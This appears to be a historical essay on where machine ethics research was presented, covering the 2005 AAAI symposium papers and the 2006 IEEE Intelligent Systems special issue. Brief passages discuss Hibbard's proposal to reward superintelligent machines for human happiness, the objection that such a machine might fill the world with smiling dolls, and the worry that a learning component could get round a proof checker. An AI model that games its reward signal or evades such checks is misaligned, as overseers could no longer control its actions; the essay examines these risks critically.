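# Where machine ethics research was presented and published, 2005–2017

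## What machine ethics was and why its meeting places matter

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act, and the study of whether and how this can be done. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase before the field existed, calling for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. In 1992 Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality*, arguably the first book devoted to modelling moral reasoning by computer. But people working on the subject had no regular place to meet until the early 2000s. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scholarly society for AI, held the first full symposium on machine ethics in November 2005. For the next twelve years, researchers presented and published their work mostly at small symposia, at philosophy conferences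 and in special issues of journals.

### Definition and neighbours

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, define the field by its aim of giving computers and robots a working capacity for moral decisions. Their leading example is a runaway driverless train, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. They ask whether the software should take account of who is on each track and, if so, how. Driverless trains in 2006 had no such information and no means of using it.

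Computer ethics is the older subject and deals with what people do with computers. For example, once anyone could duplicate a file at almost no cost, the old legal standards for intellectual property stopped working well and lawyers had to rethink copyright. The computer makes no decisions in this case. Roboethics is the applied ethics of how people design, build and use robots. One problem listed in *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) is that surgical robots may draw attention away from the patient and towards the technology. Surgeons, hospitals and the engineers who make the equipment have to deal with this problem, and the robot is not expected to.

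In practice the boundaries were less clear. Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, distinguishes thinking ethically about robots from trying to make robots think ethically, and complains that the debate sometimes blurs the two. Peter Asaro, one of the writers he surveys, identified three possible meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro wanted to address all three together because he saw the practical aim as stopping robots from doing harm and stopping humans from avoiding responsibility for it. A meeting on "robot ethics" could therefore include papers on any of these topics, and the same people appear under both labels.

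Allen and colleagues argue that machines need ethics of their own because modern systems are too complex for designers to settle every case in advance. Hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute parts to a system, and it may be that no single person or group can grasp how the whole will respond to a new situation. A software agent that does harm in ignorance is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but in a complex automaton this innocence does little to protect the people nearby. To limit harm, the system has to detect the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose among them accordingly, which is more than ordinary product safety requires. When Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, his credit card was refused at a petrol station because a central computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious. A person on the telephone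 fixed the problem. Little was at stake in that case, but Allen and colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

They deliberately set aside the old question of whether a machine could ever be a real moral agent, with free will and a mind. The three disagreed among themselves about minds in computers. Their engineering problem was to get artificial agents to act *as if* they were moral agents, and the usual name for such a machine, artificial moral agent, means no more than that. Two hard questions remain open: whose values to put in, and whether theories such as Kant's or the utilitarians', which philosophers developed without much thought for computation, can guide the design of an algorithm at all.

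Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who later introduced an issue of the journal *Topoi* on machine ethics, described researchers' motives as practical and reflexive. A practically motivated researcher wants a machine for some application and wants it to behave well. A reflexively motivated one builds a machine, or thinks through how one might be built, to better understand what ethics is or could be. One person can have both motives. Guarini preferred these terms to the usual "engineering side" and "philosophical side" because the engineer still has to work out which ethical constraints are appropriate, and the philosopher can learn from trying to make a theory run on a machine. In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues' *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson gives both motives, putting the good behaviour of autonomous systems first and getting clearer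 about ethics second. She assigns the question of whether people ought to build very intelligent machines to "machine metaethics", and Guarini also kept it separate from machine ethics proper.

### The kinds of venue

Machine ethics needed both AI researchers and ethicists. Anderson and Anderson wrote in *Machine Ethics* (2007), an article for *AI Magazine*, that each group must respect the other's expertise. But the two professions publish in different places and give credit for different things.

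The main track is the central programme of a conference. Authors submit full papers, several referees read each one, and at a leading conference the programme committee rejects most of them. Accepted papers appear in the published proceedings, which researchers across the discipline read. In computer science, such a paper counts for about as much as a good journal article does in other sciences, sometimes more, and hiring committees look for it. Philosophers on hiring committees look first for refereed journal articles and books, so a paper in the proceedings of a computing conference may mean little to them, even if the conference rejected most submissions.

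A workshop is a small meeting attached to a larger conference, with its own organisers. Papers can go from submission to presentation within four months. AAMAS's *workshop program* (2004) for that year's conference on autonomous agents set a submission deadline of 1 April, decisions on 1 May and presentations on 19 or 20 July, in the two days before the main technical programme. Review is usually lighter than for the main track, but it can still be careful. Köhler-Bußmeier, Moldt and Boissier (2009) had at least four referees read every paper for a workshop on organisational models, and accepted seven of twelve. With so few submissions, a much stricter committee would have had too few papers to hold the workshop. The readers of workshop papers are mainly the people who attend. A computer scientist gets modest credit for a workshop paper and often treats it as a first presentation of work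 that will go to a main track later, while a philosopher sees it as closer to having given a talk.

Symposia are themed meetings of one to three days. AAAI holds a spring series and an autumn series, each with several symposia running at once at one site. The convention of AISB, the British AI society, consists of symposia, and larger congresses can include them too. *The Machine Question* (2012), for example, was one of three in the ethics track of a congress in honour of Alan Turing. The organisers propose a theme, and once the society has accepted it they choose the papers themselves, often from short submissions. This suits a subject that has no referees of its own yet, but the organisers are likely to know most of the authors. A symposium ranks near a workshop for a computer scientist's career, while a philosopher can list the paper only as a presentation unless it later comes out in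 a journal.

Papers from workshops and symposia often ended up in a technical report, a numbered document that an institute or society issues under its own name. *AT2AI-6* (Jung, Michel and colleagues, 2008) contains the "working notes" of a workshop on software agents and is report 2008-01 of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. AAAI published the papers of the 2005 machine ethics symposium as its report FS-05-06. Nobody referees the papers again for such a report. It records when the work was presented and gives later writers something to cite, which matters a good deal in a new subject, but as a publication it counts for little in computer science and hardly anything in philosophy. Few people read it unless they are already looking for it.

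The order of prestige changes with a special issue. Guest editors assemble a journal issue on one theme through an open call, invitations or both, and referees normally review the articles like any others. The issue reaches the journal's ordinary subscribers, including those who would never travel to a symposium on machine ethics. Philosophers count these pieces as journal articles, though they may value them slightly less when the editors invited the authors. Computer scientists count them too, but a young researcher in a fast-moving area would usually prefer a main-track conference paper. A philosopher of machine ethics therefore had a respectable outlet once a journal published a special issue on the field, while a computer scientist who wanted the same standing among colleagues had to get past main-track referees, few of whom had any reason to know the subject.

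### When a topic becomes a field

Guarini offered two signs for judging whether machine ethics had become a field rather than an interest shared by scattered individuals. Scholars cite and build on one another's work, and they hold conferences or conference sessions on the subject. He thought most of the work before about 2000 was pioneering because there was little or nothing to build on. When he wrote, after a decade of meetings, he judged that authors were citing one another.

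He made this judgement as a participant and gave no citation counts for it. The signs are also fairly easy to satisfy, since thirty people who met every year and read one another's papers would show both, even if the rest of computer science ignored them. The signs are evidence that a group exists, but showing that outsiders pay attention to it requires other evidence, such as papers in main tracks.

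Still, the absence of the signs does seem to do some harm. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) traced the literature on a neighbouring topic, whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. He found that researchers often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests, and that discussions began without reference to earlier ones. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote of the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, but few of the articles that cited him over the following decades did more than touch on that point. Harris suggests specialised journals, conferences and research institutions, among other remedies. He has not tested this proposal, but it fits the history he describes, in which people repeatedly came to the same idea independently.

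### The gatherings before 2005

The grandest of the early meetings was the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. Gianmarco Veruggio's association, the Scuola di Robotica, organised it with Paolo Dario's laboratory in Pisa and the theologian José Maria Galvan's institute in Rome. In Veruggio and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010), Veruggio claims to have coined the word "roboethics" for the occasion. About a hundred roboticists and humanities scholars came, according to Festival della Scienza's *Anteprima di Ciao Robot* (2007), a notice for a film about the event. The closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), records a telegram from the President of Italy and a gala dinner courtesy of the casino. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who later co-edited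 a journal issue on ethics and robotics, sorted the participants into three camps: those who saw their work as purely technical and felt no moral responsibility for it, those who wanted robots to respect social conventions and help people, and those who worried about long-term questions such as the gap between rich and poor countries. The lasting result was a committee, which Kazuo Tanie, president of the robotics society within the engineers' association IEEE, proposed at the final round table. Veruggio reports that the society set it up the same year. Its members were Dario, Tanie and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist from Georgia Tech who had been at Sanremo, and they organised a workshop at the society's Barcelona conference in April 2005.

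Machine ethics began in small workshops. In 2002 George Lasker, who ran a yearly conference on systems research and cybernetics in Baden-Baden, invited Iva Smit to chair a workshop there on the cognitive, emotive and ethical aspects of decision making in humans and in AI. Wendell Wallach co-chaired it with her in later years, and participants over time included Colin Allen, Michael and Susan Anderson, Steve Torrance, Bernard Stahl, Miranda Mowbray and Nick Bostrom. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) remembers the topic as "still a pretty minor subject at that time". The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, first took it to AAAI in 2004 with "Towards Machine Ethics", a paper written with Chris Armen. It argued that adding an ethical dimension to some machines was desirable and feasible, and it described prototype systems. AAAI (2004) lists nine workshops for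 that year's conference in San Jose, none of them on ethics. The paper went to a workshop on agent organisations (how to structure groups of cooperating programs), which Dignum, Corkill and colleagues (2004) organised. The AAAI contents page places it in the "Session on Adaptation", with papers on how an agent can monitor itself and on the design of adaptive multi-agent systems. The workshop was an odd place for it, but Michael Anderson recalls in the interview with Anderson and colleagues that the prevailing view then was that the whole idea was science fiction, and that he and his colleagues kept to immediate, practical problems in the hope of changing minds. The following year the Andersons organised an AAAI symposium devoted to machine ethics.

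## The AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, November 2005

The symposium ran from Friday 4 to Sunday 6 November 2005 at the Hyatt Regency Crystal City in Arlington, Virginia. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired it. AAAI held seven other symposia at the same time, including one on programs that explain their own reasoning and one on AI in elder care. On the Thursday before, there was a one-day seminar on AI funding for anyone who had registered.

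The chairs wanted people from several disciplines to agree on common goals for machine ethics and on research agendas for reaching them. In earlier work on technology and ethics, humans had done all the ethical reasoning, and the chairs thought it was time for some machines to do part of it. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson recalled that the project was originally meant to show that systems can do things of ethical concern well before they are fully autonomous, that ethics can be represented and computed, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. Most of the technical work in Arlington was about representing and computing ethics.

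Neither an attendance figure nor the call for papers seems to survive. The machine ethics symposium probably had a timetable close to that of the eldercare symposium at the same event. The eldercare call, AAAI (2005), gave dates of 1 June for submissions (after an extension), 1 July for decisions and 13 September for final versions, so referees had a month at most.

In *Robot Be Good*, a later article for general readers, Anderson and Anderson call the event the first international symposium on machine ethics. This is fair if only the name counts, but workshops in Baden-Baden had already covered much the same questions over three summers. Wallach instead stresses that it was the first such conference backed by "the AI establishment in America". The following April, he and Colin Allen hosted a similar workshop at an artificial-life conference at Indiana University.

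### The nineteen papers

The contents page of the technical report, AAAI (2005), lists 19 papers and a preface. Four papers describe software their authors had built, four propose a system or a method for building one, and eleven make philosophical or legal arguments. A few could be grouped differently, but arguments would still make up more than half.

Four of the papers describe working software. The three chairs wrote one together, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote another, and Marcello Guarini and Bruce McLaren each wrote one alone. Their programs gave people advice, checked proofs or modelled human judgement, and none controlled a robot.

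Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki asked what statistics could do for ethics and proposed a "safety valve" for machines, based on common-sense processing. If the statistics reflect what most people think, a machine with such a valve would follow majority opinion even when the majority is wrong. Another paper proposed the Utilibot, a mobile robot that would choose its actions on utilitarian grounds. Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit compared top-down and bottom-up design. A top-down designer turns an ethical theory into procedures, while a bottom-up designer builds a system that learns or evolves towards acceptable behaviour without first stating a theory.

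Thomas Powers's *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) examines whether a machine could apply Kant's ethics. In Kant's theory, a person acts on a maxim, a personal rule such as "when I need money I will promise to repay it, knowing that I won't". The person then asks whether everyone could act on that rule. If everyone made false promises, nobody would believe promises, and the plan would defeat itself. Powers treats this as a consistency check that a computer could run to sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. The maxim alone contains too little information for a useful check, so he considers adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. But then whoever writes the additional rules largely decides the verdicts. For example, if a programmer leaves out the fact that people stop trusting liars, lying will pass the check.

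The eleven arguments included James Moor's paper on the nature and importance of machine ethics and Christopher Grau's discussion of utilitarian robots, which drew on the film *I, Robot*. Others dealt with the legal status of machines, the ethical status of autonomous robots, and technological artefacts as carriers of morality. In a second paper, "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", Bringsjord answered the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning that humans might lose control of their technology.

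Wallach similarly remembers most of the topics as philosophical, legal or "thought pieces", with only three presentations on implementations, all "pretty primitive". He does not identify the third, so he may have left out either the neural network or the theorem-proving work.

### Learning to weigh duties

The Andersons and Armen based their programs on two theories of right action. Susan and Michael Anderson explain in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that they chose this kind of theory because they were concerned with what machines do and could leave aside the metaphysical status of machines.

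The simpler theory was Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. For each person whom an action affects, the program needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from −2 to +2, for example), how long it lasts and how probable it is. It multiplies the numbers and adds up the results for everyone:

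total = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose one action gives two people mild pleasure (+1) for a day with certainty, and another gives one person strong pleasure (+2) for a day with probability 0.8. The totals are 2 and 1.6, so the program picks the first. Getting the estimates is harder than the arithmetic. The Andersons also had a philosophical objection to using this theory alone. Because it judges actions only by their consequences, it can justify violating someone's rights if enough other people benefit.

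They preferred the approach of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several duties at once, such as keeping promises, helping others and avoiding harm. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a given situation. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson says her main objection to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics is that he ranked them in a fixed order, so the top one always takes precedence, whereas she thinks any duty can sometimes be overridden.

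Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. The Andersons had a machine work one out by abstracting an ethical principle from judgements about particular cases. Their program MedEthEx applied this method to medical cases in which a patient refuses a treatment the doctor has recommended. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

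For each of the two options, a person rates how far it satisfies or violates each duty, again from −2 to +2. An ethicist supplies the right answer for a few training cases. For example, if a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief, the decision is his own and the doctor should accept it. If he refuses out of confusion or panic, the doctor should try again to persuade him. The program compares the two options duty by duty and searches for conditions that fit all the ethicist's answers. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules rather than numerical weights.

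The rule it found was that a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting the refusal would cause any harm or seriously fail to do good. A doctor can read this rule and disagree with it, which is an advantage. The Andersons also regarded the rule as a small discovery, since the principles of medical ethics they started from do not include a way to settle the conflict.

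Wallach calls MedEthEx a "lovely, little logical system" and counts only 16 possible cases in it. An ethicist could write down the answer to every one. The method becomes worthwhile if it still works with more duties and finer distinctions, but a demonstration this small can't show whether it does. The program also depends on a person to judge whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous and how much harm would follow, which is often the hardest part in a hospital.

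MedEthEx only gives advice. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Susan Anderson (2005) takes the autonomous ethical machine as the ultimate goal but recommends starting with a program that advises people. She argues that nobody has to decide whether an adviser has moral status of its own, since a human makes the final decision.

### Proving that an action is permissible

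Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello wanted a robot to act only after the action has been proved to be allowed. They worked in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Besides statements like "the robot delivers the medicine", which ordinary logic can express, a deontic logic can express "the robot ought to deliver the medicine" and has rules for what follows from it.

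They took their logic from the philosopher John Horty. At any moment, each agent has several actions available. An action usually leaves more than one future open, because other agents are acting too, and each future has a value. One action *dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. When the number of options is finite, an agent ought to bring about a result exactly when every undominated action guarantees it. For example, a robot might be able to deliver a medicine now or in an hour, while a second robot moves about the ward. If delivering now is never worse, whatever the second robot does, and is sometimes better, waiting is dominated and the robot ought to deliver now.

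The team encoded this logic in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. A checked proof shows that an action is permissible or obligatory, and its English translation can explain why the robot acted as it did.

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) describe how to restrict a robot to actions it can prove permissible under a chosen ethical code. Human overseers choose an ethical theory or a code of rules, and logicians write it in a deontic logic and implement the logic on a computer. In the paper's example, one hospital robot can switch off a patient's life support and another can delay a different patient's pain medicine. Some of the candidate codes tell the robots to do these things, and others forbid them. A theorem prover can check in advance which codes guarantee that the life support stays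 on and the medicine arrives.

A proof gives strong assurance because it covers every situation the formal description allows, including ones no tester would think of. But it covers only those situations. If the description does not mention that unplugging a machine in the corridor also cuts power to the ward, the proof will succeed and the patient may still die. The method also does not evaluate the ethical code itself. A robot with a bad code would prove its bad actions permissible, and utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which code to choose.

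### Learning and reasoning from cases

Guarini built his neural network with a philosophical question in mind, whether moral judgement depends on principles. *Generalists* hold that it does, but *particularists* such as Jonathan Dancy doubt this, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. Dancy suggested that neural networks might explain how people can judge cases well without principles. A network learns from examples, without anyone writing a moral rule into it.

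Guarini tested the suggestion with cases of killing and allowing to die. He used a simple recurrent network, which takes in the parts of a case one at a time (who did what to whom, from what motive and with what result) and keeps a trace of the earlier parts. It then classifies the case as acceptable or unacceptable. During training, a program compares each classification with Guarini's and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error. The trained network gave plausible classifications of new cases.

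This seems to favour the particularists, but Guarini concluded that they underestimate principles, because people also go back and correct their earlier classifications of cases. One way to do so is to look for a contrast case, which matches the original in nearly every respect but seems to deserve a different verdict. Suppose someone approves of letting a patient die but condemns killing a patient in otherwise identical circumstances. That person has to decide whether the difference between killing and letting die matters. If it doesn't, one of the verdicts must change. People who reason this way say which feature they think is relevant, which is close to stating a principle. A network that only classifies cases cannot correct itself this way, so it repeats any mistakes in its training examples unless someone retrains it.

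Guarini left the question open to further modelling. His later paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, again uses recurrent networks to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion. In it, he also looks for moral standards short and simple enough for a person to survey, which can guide comparisons between cases even if they never form a complete theory.

McLaren also worked from cases, but he represented them in symbols that a person could read. His two programs follow the tradition of casuistry, in which a moral adviser compares a new problem with earlier ones. The first, Truth-Teller, points out the relevant similarities and differences between two situations in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. For instance, both may involve a professional with bad news, but in one the client has asked for the truth and in the other a third person would suffer from hearing it.

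The second program, SIROCCO, deals with professional engineering. The National Society of Professional Engineers has a code of ethics and a board that publishes opinions on difficult cases. Everyone accepts rules such as the duty to put public safety first, but they are hard to apply until someone explains what counts as a danger to the public. McLaren thought that the board explains the rules by applying them, and that much of their meaning therefore comes from past cases. When a user enters a new case as a sequence of events, SIROCCO searches for past cases with a similar structure and suggests which of them, and which rules from the code, may apply.

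Neither program tells the user what to do. Wallach compared their work to a lawyer's research on a liability question. He thought the two might be useful together, with SIROCCO finding the earlier cases and Truth-Teller comparing them, but they represent cases differently and could not exchange them directly. McLaren planned to use one of the models in a computer tutor for ethics students.

This modest approach has two limits. Someone has to decide which facts of each case to record when translating it into the program's notation. A retrieval program also works best where a respected body has already decided many cases, which is true for engineers but not for household robots.

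### Steve Torrance's doubts

Steve Torrance, a philosopher at Middlesex University, raised a more basic doubt: whether anything that is clearly a machine could be a moral agent at all. Torrance (2005), in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, starts from the suggestion that human rights might one day extend to humanoid robots, together with duties towards people. He sets out what he calls the Robust Response to it, which has four parts:

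1. There is a crucial difference between organisms and "mere" machines.
2. Only organisms, natural or artificial, can have moral status in their own right.
3. Only beings that can feel are proper subjects of moral concern or moral appraisal.
4. Only organisms can feel.

People may well get attached to robots or angry with them, as they already do with washing machines. On the Robust view, these reactions may be unavoidable and designers should take them into account, but nothing about the robot itself makes them rational.

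Torrance distinguishes between moral *targets*, whose welfare limits what others may do, and moral *sources*, whose actions are open to moral judgement. Most people regard many animals as targets but not as sources. The difficult question for machine ethics is whether something can be a source without being a target. Torrance gives the example of a ski resort that lets a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. The computer's decisions affect people's lives, and one might hold it accountable in a way that one would not hold a faulty cable car. Yet it has no more interests of its own than the cable car has. He admits that such cases put the Robust view "under considerable strain".

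He defends the view with the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-creation, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell takes in material, rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Later writers in this tradition argue that this activity gives the organism purposes of its own, so food is good *for the cell* regardless of what an observer thinks. An ordinary machine has only the purposes its makers and users give it. If moral agency requires having purposes and interests of one's own, then even if the computer at the ski resort decides well, it isn't a moral agent.

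The weak point is the move from having purposes to being a moral source. Bacteria maintain themselves but aren't held morally responsible, so autopoiesis is at most one requirement among several. It isn't obviously a requirement at all if the question is only whether a machine's decisions are open to moral assessment. Torrance also accepts that engineers might build an artificial system that really does maintain itself, but he says it would no longer clearly be a machine. This means that no such system could count as a counterexample to his claim.

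Torrance argued that the Robust Response deserved careful consideration, but acknowledged that it might be wrong. He thought that even if it was correct, researchers could still build rich models of ethical reasoning and learn a lot about human morality from them. The view therefore barely undermines MedEthEx or SIROCCO, whose makers claimed no moral status for them. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that a better version of such a program will eventually be responsible for its own decisions. Torrance expected "pseudo-moral" agents to spread long before real ones and to have large effects on society, which makes the practical problem more urgent whether or not he is right about the philosophical one.

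At least one other paper in the report was critical. "Machine Ethics and Human Ethics: A Critical View" seems, from its title, to compare the two sceptically. AAAI's contents page gives only titles, so it doesn't show whether the author thought machine ethics impossible or merely badly conceived.

### Bill Hibbard's rejected paper

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted a paper about machines far more intelligent than people. The symposium chairs rejected it but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. The technical report contains nothing under the paper's title. Hibbard describes the decision in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, where he blames a poor reviewing process. No account from the chairs has come to light, so what is known about the decision comes from Hibbard.

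Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence is the ultimate source of power and that human equality depends partly on people being roughly equal in intelligence. Machines much more intelligent than people would end this rough equality. They could do every job better and more cheaply, causing 100% unemployment in a society able to make everyone rich. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine might know everybody, and so could predict and manipulate whole economies. However, people can choose machines' motives, which they could never do with their own evolved motives.

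Hibbard's proposal relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward signal and changes its behaviour to get more reward. He believed that minds consist mainly of such processes, so he proposed making machines ethical by rewarding them for the long-term happiness of all humans. Because a machine might favour immediate pleasure, he wanted it to give much greater weight to long-term satisfaction. It might also sacrifice a minority to please a majority, so it should give priority to the least happy people, a principle Hibbard took from the philosopher John Rawls. To prevent a machine from raising average happiness by causing the deaths of incurably miserable people, he suggested continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible level of happiness.

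Critics in online discussions had objected that a machine with such rewards would fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd, arguing that a superintelligent machine would recognise humans and their happiness better than people can. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because a machine could distinguish dolls from people and still make dolls if its reward signal counts them. He adds that the machine should keep relearning what happiness looks like, but this leaves open who would correct it when it learns the wrong thing.

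The second half of the paper is political. Hibbard wanted a broad public movement for regulating the design of intelligent machines, backed by international treaties and by public money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. He rejected Joy's proposed ban because he thought the benefits of the machines would be hard to resist and small groups would eventually be able to evade it.

The chairs' wish to stick to immediate problems, which Michael Anderson later described, may partly explain the rejection. But they accepted Torrance's paper on the rights of humanoid robots and another on the legal status of machines, so they did not rule out distant subjects altogether. The referees may have found the rejected paper too political, or simply weak. Hibbard writes that the symposium also turned down a paper by a well-known writer on AI ethics, whom he does not name, and that this paper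 too dealt with the practical challenges intelligent machines would pose for society. If so, the two rejections suggest a preference about subject matter, though two papers are very little evidence.

Hibbard complained that every paper in the report that discussed implementation did so in terms of logic, apart from Guarini's, and that none considered ethics at the level of rewards. The claim about logic is exaggerated. Among the eight papers on working or proposed systems, logic is central to the theorem-proving paper and to Powers's Kantian test. MedEthEx produces logical rules, but it learns them from examples, and the chairs' utilitarian program does arithmetic. McLaren's programs match and compare cases, which is symbolic reasoning but not really deduction. Rzepka and Araki's proposal is a clearer counterexample because it relies on statistics. It would have been more accurate to say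 that most of the systems used symbols that their designers had chosen.

Hibbard's criticism about reinforcement learning was better founded. None of the 19 titles mentions it and none of the four working systems uses it. The Utilibot comes nearest, because a utilitarian robot needs some quantity to maximise, but choosing the action with the best expected result is different from learning behaviour through rewards. Hibbard thought the omission serious because an intelligent machine builds its own model of the world from experience. What it learns about getting rewards could then override ethical rules added as logical statements. Bringsjord's team had a possible answer, which was to let the robot act only when a proof allows it. This works only if the learning part of the machine cannot get round the proof checker and the code covers situations that its writers did not foresee.

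Hibbard also found no serious discussion of how intelligent machines would affect society. He acknowledged that Bringsjord took up Joy's warnings, but Bringsjord did so only to rebut them. No title in the report refers to unemployment or the concentration of power.

The Andersons preferred explicit principles that a person could read before a machine acted on them. In a 2021 discussion of deep learning with colleagues, they objected that such systems arise "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data". They found it difficult to see how anyone could guarantee that such a machine would behave ethically, and they did not expect people to accept it without a guarantee. Hibbard's machine would have faced the same objection, since its behaviour would come from experience that nobody had checked in advance. He relied instead on choosing the right rewards and on public regulation.

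## The IEEE Intelligent Systems special issue of 2006 and the publications that followed it

*IEEE Intelligent Systems* was a magazine published every two months by the computer society of the engineers' association IEEE. It printed refereed articles alongside news, an editor's letter and regular columns. The 2006 contents list on the site of VLDB, a database research organisation, includes themes such as agents for the web, self-organising networks and software for healthcare. One issue had an article on removing duplicate database records and another on China's railways. Given this mixture, the readers were probably mostly engineers and applied AI researchers, with few philosophers.

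Machine ethics was the theme of the July/August 2006 issue of IEEE Intelligent Systems (volume 21, number 4), published eight months after the symposium. The guest editors, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, wrote a two-page introduction to eight articles, which run from page 12 to page 63. The issue also included pieces on AI in space and human-inspired robots, so readers interested in those topics could come across the machine ethics articles.

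The reviewing also seems to have been more thorough than the symposium's. Allen and colleagues thank anonymous referees, and Bringsjord and colleagues thank three of them for "trenchant comments and objections". Bringsjord's manuscript is dated 16 May 2006, just over six months after the meeting in Arlington.

In *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2006) expect ethicists to move towards consensus on ethical dilemmas, and they see the task of machine ethics as codifying what the ethicists agree on. Allen and colleagues, in the next article, are less confident. They point out that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no such specification and people disagree about it considerably.

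### From symposium paper to magazine article

All eight articles came from authors who had presented papers in Arlington. Moor (2006) added one word to the title of his Arlington paper to make *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, and Christopher Grau changed only a subtitle. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) chose a new title, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. The table matches the articles with the titles on AAAI's contents page.

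| Authors | Symposium paper, 2005 | Magazine article, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Machine Morality: Bottom-up and Top-down Approaches for Modeling Human Moral Faculties | Why Machine Ethics? |
| Moor | The Nature and Importance of Machine Ethics | The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics |
| Guarini | Particularism and Generalism: How AI can Help us to Better Understand Moral Cognition | Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases |
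| McLaren | Lessons in Machine Ethics from the Perspective of Two Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning | Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning: Challenges, Initial Steps, and Future Directions |
| Bringsjord and colleagues | Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic | Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots |
| Powers | Deontological Machine Ethics | Prospects for a Kantian Machine |
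| Grau | There is no I in Robot: Robotic Utilitarians and Utilitarian Robots | There Is No "I" in "Robot": Robots and Utilitarianism |
| Anderson and colleagues | Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories | An Approach to Computing Ethics |

All four teams with working software published in the magazine. Two of the four proposals also have authors in the issue, but only two of the eleven philosophical and legal arguments have a successor there. Torrance's doubts about machine agency, the "critical view" of machine ethics and the paper on the legal status of machines have none. It isn't clear whether the Andersons rejected submissions from these authors or never received any. The selection suited an engineering magazine, but it showed readers fewer doubts about the field than the participants had expressed in Arlington.

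Allen, Wallach and Smit changed their symposium paper the most. The paper compares two ways of designing a moral machine, while their 2006 article argues that the field should exist and discusses design more briefly. They published the older text in 2008, under almost the same title, in the journal special issue *Ethics and artificial agents*.

Anderson and colleagues' 2005 title gave Bentham's and Ross's theories roughly equal prominence, but the article gives Bentham a few paragraphs and is mostly about MedEthEx, a program that advises on patients who refuse treatment. Jeremy, their program for Bentham's theory, simplifies the arithmetic by using rough estimates of pleasure and likelihood and leaving out how long the pleasure lasts.

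They also show how small the problem is. Accepting a refusal may allow severe harm, some harm or none. The patient may lose a significant improvement in quality of life, a slight one or none. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, so Wallach's figure of 16 was presumably a slip of memory. After four training cases, MedEthEx had a rule that covered the other fourteen. The team takes this as support for its approach. But the correct answers came from the work of two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist, so the result shows only that the program can learn their judgements from a few examples.

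Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello moved from a particular logic to a general method and made a larger claim for it, suggesting in the abstract that formal logic could "preclude doomsday scenarios of malicious robots taking over the world". A proof can restrain a robot only if its builders want it restrained, so the method offers little protection against a malicious builder.

Guarini's new title emphasises the correction of earlier verdicts. From this he concluded that anyone who builds a machine that cannot revise what it first learned in training is assuming that the designer made no mistakes.

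Powers considers a machine that builds up a set of Kantian maxims, testing each new maxim for consistency with those it has already accepted. The machine would need default reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until something defeats it. The maxims it ends up with would then depend on the order in which it considers them. A hospital robot that first accepted "always tell patients the truth" might later reject "never upset a patient", while a robot that accepted the rule about upsetting patients first might reject the one about truth. Powers recognizes that the machine needs rules of priority, but the fact that it accepted a moral rule first is a poor reason for it to keep that rule.

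McLaren's and Grau's papers seem to have changed less. McLaren describes the same two programs, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, and Grau again starts from the film *I, Robot*.

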